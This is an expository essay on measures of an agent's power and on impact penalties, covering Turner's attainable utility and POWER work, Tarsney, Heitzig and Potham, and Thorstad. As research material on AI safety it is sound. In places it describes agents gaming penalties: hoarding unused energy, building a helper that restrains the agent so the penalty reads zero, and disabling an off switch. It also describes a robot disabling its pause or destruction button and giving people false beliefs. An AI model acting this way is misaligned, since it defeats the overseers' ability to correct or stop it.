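Measuring an agent's energy doesn't detect improvements in its machinery, so the obvious correction is to include efficiency in the formula. There are two ways to do this, and their results can move in opposite directions. Multiplying energy by efficiency estimates how much the agent can do in total, while dividing what the agent can do by its energy estimates how efficiently it uses that energy.

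The pebble machine's efficiency is 1/c, the number of pebbles it converts per unit of energy. The table uses the earlier example of an agent that can take 20 units from a neighbour's shed or improve its own machine.

| | Energy | Cost per use | Energy × efficiency | Reachable arrangements | Bits per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 10 | 3 pebbles | 4.70 bits | 0.157 |
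| After taking the fuel | 50 | 10 | 5 pebbles | 5 bits | 0.100 |
| After improving the machine | 30 | 6 | 5 pebbles | 5 bits | 0.167 |

The product rises from 3 to 5 whether the agent improves its machine or takes the fuel. The ratio rises slightly in the first case and falls by more than a third in the second. If a designer penalised a rising ratio, the agent could avoid the penalty by collecting energy it had no use for.

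### White's product and Kardashev's energy scale

The American anthropologist Leslie White proposed the product in 1943 as a law of cultural development. Wikipedia's *White's law* gives it as

C = E × T,

where C is the degree of cultural development, E is the energy each person uses per year and T is the efficiency of the tools that use it. Because White's E is an amount per year, it is a wattage and not a stock like the battery's 30 units. It is also an amount per head, so a society twice as large gets the same score. Someone measuring an agent's power would want the total.

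In the formula, doubling T has the same effect as doubling E, but White still thought energy mattered more. In a 1949 passage, he wrote that "tools are merely the means that serve this power", and that more energy leads to better tools (quoted in Freitas 1979, *Xenology*). If he was right, T tends to rise with E, and energy alone will rank most societies in the same order as E × T.

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by energy use alone, without correcting for the efficiency of their tools. His scale runs from civilisations that use about as much energy as humanity did then, through those that use the whole output of a star, to those that use the output of a galaxy. A star's output is about 10¹⁴ times what humanity was using, and a galaxy's is about 10¹¹ times a star's, so a thousandfold difference in efficiency hardly matters. Kardashev also wanted to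 know how strong a radio signal a civilisation could send, which depends mostly on energy. But for an impact penalty, a doubling of an agent's power is a large change, and an agent can achieve it through efficiency alone.

The product of energy and efficiency is the better estimate of what an agent can do today, but its stock of energy is a better guide to how much it would gain from a better machine. An agent with 60 units of energy and a machine that takes 20 per use has a product of 3, and so does an agent with 3 units and a machine that takes 1. If both get a machine that takes 0.5 units per use, the first agent can use it 120 times and the second only six.

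### A century of growth in the United States

Economic history provides a test of energy multiplied by efficiency against energy alone. In *Accounting for growth*, Ayres and Warr (2005) tried to reproduce the growth of the United States economy since 1900 using a production function, a formula that calculates output from amounts of capital, labour and other inputs. They compared two candidates for the energy input: raw exergy, which is the usable energy in fuels and materials, and useful work, which is exergy multiplied by the efficiency with which the economy converts it into motion, heat and so on.

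With raw exergy, the formula reproduced the century's growth only when Ayres and Warr added a separate multiplier for "technical progress", which then accounted for most of the growth. When they replaced raw exergy with useful work, the formula followed the real economy closely from 1900 until the mid-1970s without the multiplier, except during brief disruptions. The fit was weaker afterwards, and they suspected that information technology had become a further input. *Useful work and information as drivers of economic growth* (Warr and Ayres, 2012) dates the end of the period their original model explains to 1973–74.

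The close match between useful work and growth is fairly good evidence for including efficiency. According to Ayres and Warr, models that use energy without efficiency work for two or three decades at most before they need recalibrating. The match is weaker evidence that useful work causes growth. Many economists think that growth causes energy use, which would produce the same match, and Ayres and Warr accept that the match alone can't show which causes which.

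Furse (2025), in *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?*, objects to the production function itself. In the standard theory, each extra unit of energy becomes more valuable without limit as energy runs out, so an economy could keep producing with almost none. That contradicts the second law of thermodynamics, and Furse argues that putting useful work into the function leads to further contradictions. He doesn't object to useful work as a measure, and uses it in an identity of his own:

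output per worker = energy per worker × efficiency × output per unit of useful work

The energy here is what consumers receive, such as electricity or petrol. White's product covers only the first two terms. The last term rises when people find a better use for the same work, for example by making a lighter drinks can. In Furse's data, the energy delivered per worker worldwide has been largely stable since the 1970s, so a measure based on it alone would have missed nearly all the growth in productivity since then.

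His account also shows how easily a measurer could apply an efficiency to the wrong energy input. In one example, 0.27 units of coal produce 0.08 units of electricity, which a lamp turns into 0.02 units of light. The efficiency is 25 per cent measured from the electricity and 7.4 per cent measured from the coal, so multiplying the coal by 25 per cent would give more than three times the actual amount of light.

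"Efficiency" can also refer to either energy or exergy, which is the capacity to do work. An oil furnace rated at 85 per cent puts 85 per cent of the fuel's energy into the room as heat. But heat in a room at 20 °C can do very little work when it is 0 °C outside, so the furnace preserves only about 6 per cent of the fuel's exergy. Much more improvement is possible than the 85 per cent rating suggests, because the same fuel could have generated electricity and heated the room as well.

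### Dividing achievement by resources

The ratio has a different history. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to measure how much an agent achieves, and then suggested dividing it by the resources used. To find the achievement, the measurer ranks every possible outcome by the agent's own preferences and counts those at least as good as the one the agent produced:

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

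An agent that hits a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits.

Suppose the pebble agent wants as much obsidian as possible and converts three of its five pebbles. Of the 32 possible arrangements, 16 have at least three obsidian pebbles, so it scores 1 bit. If it converts all five, it scores 5 bits. Another agent wants exactly the three left-hand pebbles converted and prefers that to every other arrangement. It scores 5 bits for converting them, though the same physical change earned the first agent only 1. In a later post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky says that the calculation needs both a preference ordering and a way to weigh the possible outcomes, and that nobody can do it exactly for most real problems.

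The ratio is the number of bits divided by the units of energy. With the old machine, the obsidian-loving agent's ratio is 1/30, or 0.033 bits per unit. With the machine that needs 6 units per pebble, it is 5/30, or 0.167. The ratio rises fivefold, although the agent converts only two more pebbles.

Yudkowsky proposed the division after hearing a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. The suggestion reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that people count lines of code as produced when they should count them as spent. On this view, memory and processing power are resources a system uses up, and intelligence is efficient optimisation. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because it uses much more time and material than engineers do, although engineers still can't build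 a butterfly.

But in *Optimization* he judges whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale by how powerfully it optimises, before any division. This seems right, because a safe's owner loses just as much whether an agent opens it by trying every combination or by working out the code.

One reader complained that without allowing for time, resources or the number of attempts, the best method is usually to try everything. Robin Hanson similarly asked how the undivided measure differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Both are good objections to using the undivided measure for intelligence, but including what wealth and brute force can achieve is an advantage when measuring power.

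The division also requires a list of resources. A reader of the follow-up post *Economic Definition of Intelligence* argued that this list depends on the agent's goal, because something is a resource for an agent only if using it means giving up something else the agent wants. If the pebble agent cares only about obsidian, energy left over after it has converted the whole tray is worthless to it. It therefore has no reason to save energy and could achieve everything it wants with a very poor ratio.

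### Bits per joule for learning and control

Koichi Takahashi and Yusuke Hayashi work out the ratio in much more detail in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, where they define one ratio for what an agent learns and another for what it can control. They present these as a reproducible way to report efficiency, not as a universal score for intelligence.

The learning ratio uses a quantity they call epiplexity, the amount of structure in the environment that the agent's internal state has captured:

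epiplexity gained per joule = I(W after; Z | W before) / energy consumed

W is the agent's internal state, including its memory, and Z is the set of hidden facts about its environment. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Including the "W before" term ensures that only new information counts. Suppose each of the five pebbles is equally likely to be solid or hollow, so there are 5 bits to learn. If the agent uses 6 joules to weigh three pebbles and remember the results, it learns 3 bits, or 0.5 bits per joule. Weighing the same three again uses more energy but gives it no new information.

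In most real settings nobody can write down Z, so Takahashi and Hayashi suggest looking for the shortest description of the agent's data that a computer with a stated budget can find. Part of the description is a model of the regularities, and the rest is detail the model doesn't explain. The model's length stands in for epiplexity, although they don't claim the two are equal.

The control ratio is empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry into its later observations, per joule of average energy cost:

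empowerment per joule = maximum over p(a) of [ information carried / average energy used ]

A switch shows how badly a measure in bits per joule can fail. Suppose flipping it takes 1 joule and leaving it alone takes nothing. If the agent flips it half the time, its choice carries 1 bit and uses 0.5 joules on average, which is 2 bits per joule. If it flips the switch once in a hundred times, the choice carries only 0.081 bits but uses 0.01 joules on average, which is 8.1 bits per joule. At once in a million, the figure is about 21. It grows without limit as flips become rarer, so the maximum is infinite.

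If the switch also draws 1 joule while it waits, and we count that energy, the best possible figure is 0.69 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting both the total energy and the extra energy above a stated do-nothing policy, because either one alone is ambiguous.

Counting all the energy makes the ratio finite, but the ratio still doesn't measure power. Compare a device that gives 1 bit of control for 1 joule with an agent that has 20 bits of control for 1,000 joules. The device scores 1 bit per joule, 50 times the agent's 0.02, even though it can choose between only two outcomes and the agent can choose among about a million. If the agent found a way to get the same 20 bits for 10 joules, its ratio would rise a hundredfold, but it would have no new outcomes to choose from unless it used the saved energy for something else.

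Takahashi and Hayashi prefer to report a curve of the maximum empowerment available at each energy budget. This suits a safety designer much better than a single ratio, because the curve shows total ability and shifts when machines improve. For the pebble agent with a battery and a machine that takes 10 units, the curve gives 2.58 bits at 10 units, 4 bits at 20 and 4.70 bits at 30. The better machine raises the last figure to 5 bits.

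Their curve limits the average energy an agent uses, while a battery limits the most it can use. If the agent picks each of the 32 arrangements equally often, it converts 2.5 pebbles and uses 25 units on average. An average limit of 25 units on their curve thus gives the full 5 bits, even though converting all five pebbles takes 50 units. An agent with 25 units in its battery can convert at most two pebbles and has only 4 bits.

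### Energy consumed, heat lost and what lies outside the boundary

The joules in these ratios depend on what the measurer counts. Takahashi and Hayashi require an accounting boundary, a statement of which energy flows are included. Inside it, the energy balance is

energy consumed = heat released + change in internal energy + work delivered outside + energy stored for later

Suppose a robot with 20 bits of control consumes 1,000 joules. It releases 600 as heat, uses 300 to lift a crate outside the boundary and stores 100 in a spring. It has 0.02 bits of control per joule consumed but 0.033 per joule of heat. Thermodynamic limits such as Landauer's apply to the heat, while an ordinary meter measures consumption, so anyone substituting one for the other has to show that the work and stored energy are small. The robot can still use the 100 joules in the spring, so a measure of its power should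 count its available energy as having fallen by only 900.

A badly placed boundary can inflate the ratio by any amount. If the robot uses 10 joules itself and a distant data centre uses the other 990 to do the robot's calculations, a boundary around the robot gives 2 bits per joule instead of 0.02. A penalty on energy use with the same boundary would miss 99 per cent of the energy used.

Takahashi and Hayashi give a more extreme case, in which blank computer memory enters the boundary without being counted as an energy input. A computer can copy information into blank memory by reversible steps, which in principle release arbitrarily little heat if the computer runs slowly enough, so the bits learned per joule of heat have no upper limit. Blanking the memory used energy outside the boundary, and once the measurer includes that energy, Landauer's limit applies again. Because running slowly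 reduces the heat, they also ask for the time taken, along with details such as the sensors' resolution and whether the system returns to its starting state.

They have not yet applied their ratios to real systems, and give concrete benchmarks as the next step.

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) leaves energy out of the score and accounts for the use of physical resources separately. The score is the proportional increase in the probability of a rare but valid outcome, relative to its probability without intervention. If a seed has a one in a thousand chance of taking root and a gardener raises that to one in two, the score is (0.5 − 0.001) / 0.001 = 499. The outcome must be valid by a standard the measurer chooses, which prevents random noise from scoring well.

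Chattopadhyay's measure adds a baseline that Yudkowsky's count lacks. Water collected in a valley is a very unusual arrangement compared with a random one, but it gets there without help, so an agent scores nothing for it. The scores can still be far out of proportion to anything people would call power. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by speed, would score about 10³¹⁴⁶ for lowering a gas's entropy by 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin, which at room temperature corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules of heat.

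### Why one efficiency factor isn't enough

Multiplying energy by efficiency remains the more promising way to correct the measure of power, but it requires a single number for efficiency, and most agents have many machines. Suppose an agent has a pebble machine and a loom that each use 10 units of energy per job. Both are then improved, so that the pebble machine uses 2 units and the loom uses 8. The agent's overall gain in efficiency depends on which jobs it does.

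| Ten jobs | Energy before | Energy after | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pebbles, 1 cloth | 100 | 26 | 3.8 times |
| 5 pebbles, 5 cloths | 100 | 50 | 2 times |
| 1 pebble, 9 cloths | 100 | 74 | 1.4 times |

All three answers are correct. The designer could fix the mix at five of each, but the agent doesn't have to keep to that mix. Now that pebbles take so little energy, the agent may well convert more of them, and if it converts only pebbles, the gain is fivefold.

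A national average efficiency can also change when no device has become more efficient, because it depends on how energy is divided among uses. Smil (2017), in *Energy and Civilization*, puts the average efficiency of the world's energy use at no more than 20 per cent in 1900, over 35 per cent in 1950 and 50 per cent in 2015. Natural gas furnaces and boilers often exceed 90 per cent, while petrol engines in cars are much less efficient. Suppose a town uses half its energy in furnaces at 90 per cent and half in cars at 25 per cent, which averages 57.5 per cent. In a cold winter people drive less and heat more, and the furnaces' share rises to 80 per cent. The average rises to 77 per cent, although the furnaces and cars are no more efficient than before.

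Ayres and Warr corrected for efficiency by dividing the economy's energy by fuel, sector and use, and estimating an efficiency for each part. Furse mentions a deeper doubt, that a joule of petrol and a joule of electricity are too different to add together. He replies that every aggregate leaves out differences, and that this one leaves out fewer than gross domestic product does. This defence is reasonable for a country, where statisticians can see what people use energy for and the mix of uses usually changes slowly.

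Measuring efficiency over the usual mix of jobs is much less convincing when the agent's future behaviour is in question. Suppose an agent has done 99 pebble conversions for every hole it has drilled, and each job takes 10 units of energy. It then improves its drill so that a hole takes 0.1 units. A hundred jobs in the usual mix now take 990.1 units instead of 1,000, so the agent's measured efficiency rises by 1 per cent. But with 30 units in its battery, it can now drill 300 holes instead of three. For the measure to reflect this, the designer would have to give more weight to jobs the agent has hardly ever done, and so decide in advance which of its possible actions are worth worrying about.

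## Measuring attainable goals instead of resources

Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, begins with deciding which possible actions are worth worrying about. The designer lists some goals, works out how well the agent could achieve each one, and penalises actions that would change how well it could do so. Energy doesn't appear in the formula, so it matters only when having more or less of it would change the agent's ability to achieve one of the goals.

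Leaving aside the scaling, for which the paperclip device was one proposal, the penalty for an action a is

penalty(a) = (1/N) × sum over goals i of | Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅) |

N is the number of goals and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(a) is the attainable utility of goal i, which is the best score the agent could expect on that goal if it took action a now and pursued only goal i from then on. The vertical bars take the absolute value of each difference, so gains and losses both increase the penalty. The designer multiplies the penalty by λ and subtracts it from the task reward. The agent never pursues the listed goals, which are used only to measure what it could achieve.

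### Three goals for the pebble machine

Suppose the designer gives the pebble agent three such goals, each scored from 0 to 1. The score for "make obsidian" is the share of the five pebbles the agent converts, the score for "keep energy" is the share of its 30 units that remains, and the score for "keep pebbles" is the share of the pebbles that stay plain. The table shows the best attainable score on each goal before and after five events.

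| Event | Make obsidian | Keep energy | Keep pebbles | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn 10 units, cost per use 10 | 0.6 → 0.4 | 1 → 0.67 | 1 → 1 | 0.18 |
| Burn 10 units, cost per use 6 | 1 → 0.6 | 1 → 0.67 | 1 → 1 | 0.24 |
| Burn 10 units, cost per use 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0.67 | 1 → 1 | 0.11 |
| Cost falls from 10 to 6, energy unchanged | 0.6 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.13 |
| Convert one pebble, cost per use 10 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 1 → 0.67 | 1 → 0.8 | 0.18 |

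An energy meter does not detect the change in the fourth row, but this measure shows a gain of 0.13. In the first three rows, the penalty for the same 10 units rises and then falls as the machine improves. The loss in bits followed the same pattern on the tray of twenty pebbles.

An energy meter is a special case of this measure, with "keep energy" as the only goal. It shows a loss of 0.33 in every row except the fourth, where it shows no loss.

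The penalty doesn't show whether the agent has become stronger or weaker. Using 10 units of energy on experiments that reduce the energy needed per use from 10 units to 4 raises the obsidian score by 0.4 and lowers the energy score by 0.33, so the average absolute change is (0.4 + 0.33 + 0)/3 = 0.24. The penalty is also 0.24 for burning 10 units when each use takes 6, which only leaves the agent with less energy. This may be acceptable for a penalty, since a cautious designer might want to discourage both, but measuring whether an agent is gaining power also requires the direction of the change.

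### Averaging over goals: the POWER formula

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure power itself instead of changes in it. They write it in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [ V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here s is the current state, and R is a reward function, which gives each state a number. The measurer chooses a probability distribution over reward functions and averages over it. V\*_R(s, γ) is the most reward an agent could collect under R from s onwards. The discount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its value.

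The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change the reward it gets there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

In the simplest case, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3. If it can stay in only one and has to leave the other after each visit, its POWER is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

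For a very patient agent whose reward depends only on the pebble tray, POWER is close to k/(k + 1), where k is the number of arrangements it can reach. When the agent has 30 units and each use of the machine takes 10, POWER is about 26/27, or 0.963. Losing 10 units lowers it to 16/17, or 0.941, and improving the machine so that each use takes 6 units raises it to 32/33, or 0.970. POWER ranks these situations in the same order as the count of arrangements, but the differences are tiny because the best of 26 random draws is already close to 1. The improvement that added 0.13 with the three hand-picked goals adds only 0.007 with these random ones.

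POWER can also barely change when an agent loses energy. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. If an agent with γ = 0.99 drains its battery but can refill it from a socket in one step, its POWER falls by at most 0.01, even though its stored energy has fallen to zero. This seems right as long as the socket works and the description of the world leaves out the power station's fuel.

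### Which goals to include

The choice of goals can reverse the result. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward function in the distribution rewards being switched off, the off state has the highest POWER. They therefore consider shuffling the rewards among the states. Starting from any distribution, more of the shuffles favour a state with many options than favour one with few, provided the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller. This supports a ranking of the two states but doesn't measure how far apart they are.

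The size of an attainable utility penalty depends just as much on the list of goals. Suppose the designer adds seven goals that don't depend on energy, such as keeping the shed door shut, to the original three. Burning 10 units when each use takes 10 then scores 0.05 instead of 0.18. The designer could compensate by raising λ, but an action that affected all ten goals would then get a much heavier penalty than before.

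In Turner's first experiments, a computer generated the goals at random. He said on the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2021 that when he wrote that paper in 2019, he had no formal explanation for why preserving an agent's ability to achieve random goals should protect anything people care about. His informal explanation was that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. An agent that dies can't achieve any goal, and one that gets faster is probably better at achieving most of them. He worked on POWER partly to find out what features of the world cause this.

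*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* reports cautious behaviour in later tests, which used larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Turner said on AXRP that a single randomly generated goal was enough in those environments, and that the agent sometimes earned more task reward than one with no penalty. This is good evidence that the list of goals needn't grow with the size of the world, but weaker evidence about goals whose attainability doesn't change along with that of the others, like "keep pebbles", which none of the energy losses in the table affected.

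A contributor to the forum discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* doubts that any impact measure can be both useful and free of human values. They suggest choosing goals that reward a broad sample of what people care about and trusting that the rest will follow. On this view, the measure only has to be easier to build than a full account of human values. That standard is sensible, but it gives up some of the original appeal of impact measures, which was that the designer wouldn't have to say what matters.

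Filan also asked why the penalty concerns the robot's abilities, since the loss that matters when a robot breaks a vase is the owner's. Turner replied that it is hard to list what a human can do, whereas a designer already knows which actions the robot can take. He argued that as long as people can correct the robot and it can still do what they want, people can achieve at least as much as it can. He admitted that the robot's abilities and its owner's can differ, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute. In a more serious case, an agent could still be able to heat a house after the owner has lost the key and can't get in.

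### What the agent expects to be able to do

Qᵢ is a forecast, so it depends on what the agent believes about future machines. Suppose each use of the machine takes 10 units today, and the agent thinks there is an even chance that this will fall to 2 before it uses the machine. Its expected score for making obsidian is 0.8 with 30 units and 0.7 with 20. The penalty for burning 10 units is 0.14, halfway between the penalties for the 10-unit and 2-unit machines. If the agent is certain of the improvement, the penalty is 0.11, even if the agent is wrong and the true loss is 0.18.

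Measuring attainable goals correctly averages over what the agent could achieve rather than over the resources needed per use. But the measurer still needs a forecast of technology, and that forecast is now part of the agent's estimate of its own abilities, where it is harder to check than a figure for resource units per use.

The same problem arises with an agent that could make the improvement itself as with the agent that has a neighbour's fuel within easy reach. If it knows how to reduce consumption to 6 units per use, it can already attain a score of 1 for obsidian, whether it starts work on the machine now or a step later. Making the improvement therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty. The gain of 0.13 in the table appears only if the agent would otherwise miss the chance, for example because the one engineer who can help is leaving today. Extending the period of inaction helps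 only if the chance disappears during that period.

### Narrow and general improvements

Turner wanted his paperclip agent to make narrow improvements in production because a general improvement, such as a powerful new algorithm, would also make it better at avoiding correction. If the reward function turns out to be wrong, people can still switch off an agent that has become good only at making paperclips.

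The agent with a pebble machine, a loom and a drill shows how far the formula captures this. It has 30 units of energy, and each job takes 10. The designer scores each of three goals (obsidian, cloth and holes) by the number of jobs the agent could do with all its energy, divided by six. A better lens halves the energy needed for pebbles, which raises the obsidian score from 0.5 to 1, an average change of 0.17 across the three goals. A better motor halves the energy needed for all three jobs, an average change of 0.5. If the agent's actual task is also to make obsidian, each improvement raises its task reward by 0.5. With λ at 2, the lens gives a net gain of 0.17 and the motor a net loss of 0.5, so the agent improves only the lens.

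That is what Turner hoped for, but the formula gives a sliding scale instead of a fixed cutoff. With λ at 0.5 the agent would accept both improvements, and with λ at 4 it would reject both. The scores also depend on which goals are on the list. If the single random goal is cloth, the lens scores 0 and the motor 0.5, but if it is obsidian, both score 0.5.

Scoring each goal separately also misses that energy saved on pebbles can be spent on cloth, because Qᵢ assumes that the agent devotes its whole battery to one goal. The designer could include a mixed goal, such as two pebbles and two cloths, which takes 40 units before the better lens and 30 afterwards. But the designer would have to think of each mixture to include, and the number of possible mixtures grows very quickly.

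Turner's distinction concerns how many goals an improvement serves, not how much harm it could do, so a narrow improvement isn't always safe. A much more efficient way to make one particular poison, for example, affects very few goals on any broad list. And because each score is capped at 1, a drill that can make 300 holes instead of three gets the same 0.17 as one that can make six.

### Penalising the agent for its own goal

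In 2020 Turner proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and using the agent's own goal in the penalty. He worried that a clever agent could become much better at its own goal while its measured abilities stayed the same. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is survival. The agent could build a machine that monitors its behaviour and restrains it whenever it starts to pursue survival for its own sake. It could then gain as much power as it liked without raising its attainable score for survival. This wouldn't work if the penalty used the agent's own goal. If that goal is making obsidian, for example, any improvement at making obsidian would raise the score being measured.

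The new penalty is

λ × max( V(a) − V(∅), 0 ) / (loss from idling for one step)

V(a) is how well the agent could expect to do at its own goal from the next step onwards if it takes action a, and V(∅) is the same if it does nothing. Immediate reward doesn't count, because the designer wants the agent to earn it. Losses in the agent's ability to achieve its goal don't count either, because cautious plans often cause them and the designer doesn't want to discourage such plans.

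The division keeps the penalty from vanishing when every difference is small. For example, if a plan is worth 1 in total, γ is 0.99 and the first step brings no reward, the agent's prospects are worth 1/0.99, or 1.0101, after that step and still 1 after an idle step. The difference is 0.0101. The idle step delays the whole plan, which lowers its value by 0.01. Dividing the difference by this loss gives about 1, so the penalty for the first step of the agent's best plan is roughly λ.

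Turner tested the new version on the board with the off switch. The old agent disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less, and the new one only when λ was 0.125 or less. This is a clear improvement on one small board, but Turner left open whether the formula would encourage mild plans in richer environments.

However, the change seems to remove the distinction between narrow and general improvements. For an agent that wants obsidian, tuning the pebble machine and taking a neighbour's fuel both raise the attainable score from 0.6 to 1. If either is the first step of the agent's best plan and brings its reward later, the penalty is about λ. The formula therefore penalises the narrow improvement that Turner wanted to encourage, and only the old list of other goals could have shown that the improvement was narrow.

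The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described another way to avoid the new penalty, though Turner credits someone called Ofer with pointing it out first. The agent builds a helper to pursue its goal. If the agent finishes the helper on time, the helper spends its first turn restraining the agent and then starts work. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes late, the helper starts work immediately. The helper starts work in the same turn either way, so building and pausing leave the agent with the same prospects, and the penalty is zero at every step. Once the helper exists, it can restrain the agent so that acting and doing nothing have the same result.

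Armstrong argued more generally that an agent can undermine the method if it can restrict its own future actions, because doing so changes what counts as attainable. Turner mostly agreed. He expected further changes to the design to deal with the problem, but he accepted that none of his other improvements had solved it.

By the time of the AXRP interview, he was less hopeful about the method for very capable systems, partly because of competition between firms. Even if λ perfectly controlled how much impact to allow, each firm would be tempted to allow a little more, and he expected someone to allow too much.

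### Situations that no single number can rank

If an agent's own goal is a poor measure of its power and the choice of other goals is arbitrary, we might want a definition of power that works for any goal. Tarsney tries four such definitions. The first compares two situations by whether one offers everything the other does. The second is stricter and requires the better situation to extend what the agent can do in every direction, so that the agent could improve on any result available in the worse one. He proves that an agent with randomly generated preferences will almost certainly choose more power in this second sense, even if that requires some small sacrifice.

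Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might give an agent this second kind of power, though he warns that this involves a good deal of idealisation. In the pebble tray, for example, going from 20 units of energy to 30 makes ten more arrangements reachable, but an agent that wants the tray left alone can already guarantee that. The extra energy increases its power in the first sense but not in the second.

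The other two definitions use the same tests but let the measurer relabel the outcomes. Under the first test with relabelling, an agent that can reach 11 arrangements has more power than one that can reach six, even if the first agent can't reach some of those six. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one. But some pairs remain unranked even with relabelling, and an example shows why nobody can rank them all.

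Suppose an agent faces five possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one of them, leaving the other four equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/7, leaving 1/7 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster scores 1 in the first position and 6/7 in the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome scores 1/4 in the first and 3/7 in the second. If the measurer draws the value of each outcome at random between 0 and 1, as in the POWER examples, the agent's score averages 0.583 in the first position and 0.595 in the second. The formula therefore ranks the second position slightly higher, but that ranking reflects the measurer's choice of distribution more than it reflects either position.

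This difficulty is smaller for extremely powerful agents. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would rank near the top on all these definitions, so Tarsney thinks the case for power-seeking is most informative about agents with a real chance of becoming that powerful. He expects it to predict rather little in a crowded world where no agent can hope for that much power. Huge differences in these scores are probably also more reliable than small ones.

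Tarsney also notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. In his example, a group of friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would accept anything one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. A measure of an agent's own power can't show whether other people have lost any, so a designer worried about that has to measure their power.

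### Measuring what people can achieve

Heitzig and Potham do this, and they want an AI system to increase people's power instead of merely limiting its own. Their measure for one person is

power in bits = log₂ of the sum over goals g of V(g)²

V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g, given how the AI system and other people behave and how often the person makes mistakes. Squaring V(g) gives more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably, and the exponent can be adjusted. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes gets log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses with four different results can get any one result with probability ½, which gives log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

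For a person who never makes mistakes, and whose possible goals are the arrangements of the tray, 30 units at a cost of 10 gives 4.70 bits, the same as the count. If the person makes mistakes, more options can mean less power. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their system would offer about e^β − 1 options, where β is the person's level of rationality, or about 19 options at β = 3. If this person had to choose directly from all the reachable arrangements, the new machine's improvement from 26 arrangements to 32 would lower the score from 2.37 bits to 2.31.

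Several people's scores are combined in a way meant to keep the system from concentrating power in a few hands. Each person contributes −1 divided by the sum inside the logarithm. A person with two certain options contributes −1/2, and a person with only one contributes −1. Giving more options to someone who already has two raises their contribution by less than 1/2, however many are added, so no gain to one such person makes up for taking an option from someone else who has two and leaving them with only one.

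In a test of the idea on a small board, a locked door stood between a person and their goal, which the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the calculation can produce helpful behaviour without anyone telling the robot what the person wants, though a board with one door is a very easy test.

Heitzig and Potham's analysis of other situations is less reassuring. The robot would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it rated its own help highly enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when that helped them coordinate. And if it did research that only it could fully understand, its own power might grow faster than people's, which a measure of human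 power alone wouldn't show. Heitzig and Potham call for thorough independent attempts to break the approach.

### Dreamland

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) criticises the use of results like those about POWER to predict that AI will disempower humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A theorem that counts reward functions leaves out what designers choose and what the agent understands about right and wrong. Similarly, someone deciding whether to help an old lady has many more harmful options than kind ones, but that is no reason to expect harm.

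These objections to a prediction are strong, but they matter less for a measurement, since a designer may want to know what an agent could do whether or not it would. But one of Thorstad's examples also affects the measurement. The argument that agents avoid being switched off relies on treating "off" as a single state. Thorstad imagines replacing it with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things like counting sheep, and which it can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

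With 99 dream states and random rewards, a very patient agent has a POWER of 0.99 in Dreamland, compared with 0.963 for one with 30 units of energy and a working pebble machine. Thorstad argues that a defender of POWER has two possible replies. One is that a sensible agent would treat all the dream states alike, which means looking at how agents value states instead of counting the states. The other is that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case people could remove the danger by telling them about Dreamland. The first reply is much more plausible, but anyone measuring power must still decide which differences between states matter.

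Thorstad also objects to modelling very intelligent systems as simple maximisers of reward. Turner has since attached a warning to his posts that treating reward functions as goals can seriously mislead people about how AI works. He says that in training, a reward acts less like a target and more like a setting for how strongly the system learns from each example. If he is right, a system trained with a power penalty subtracted from its reward would learn from examples in which low-power behaviour scored better, but it wouldn't necessarily try to keep its power low. Its behaviour in a new situation would depend on what it had learned from those examples. Such a system could still be tested on a range of tasks, but each test gives only the score it got on that occasion, which may be lower than Qᵢ, the best score it could possibly get.

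## Electricity and computing power as measures of AI systems

Testing what an AI system can do is slow and may understate its abilities, so governments and researchers often measure resources instead. They usually measure the computation used to train a model or the wattage of the data centres that train and run it.

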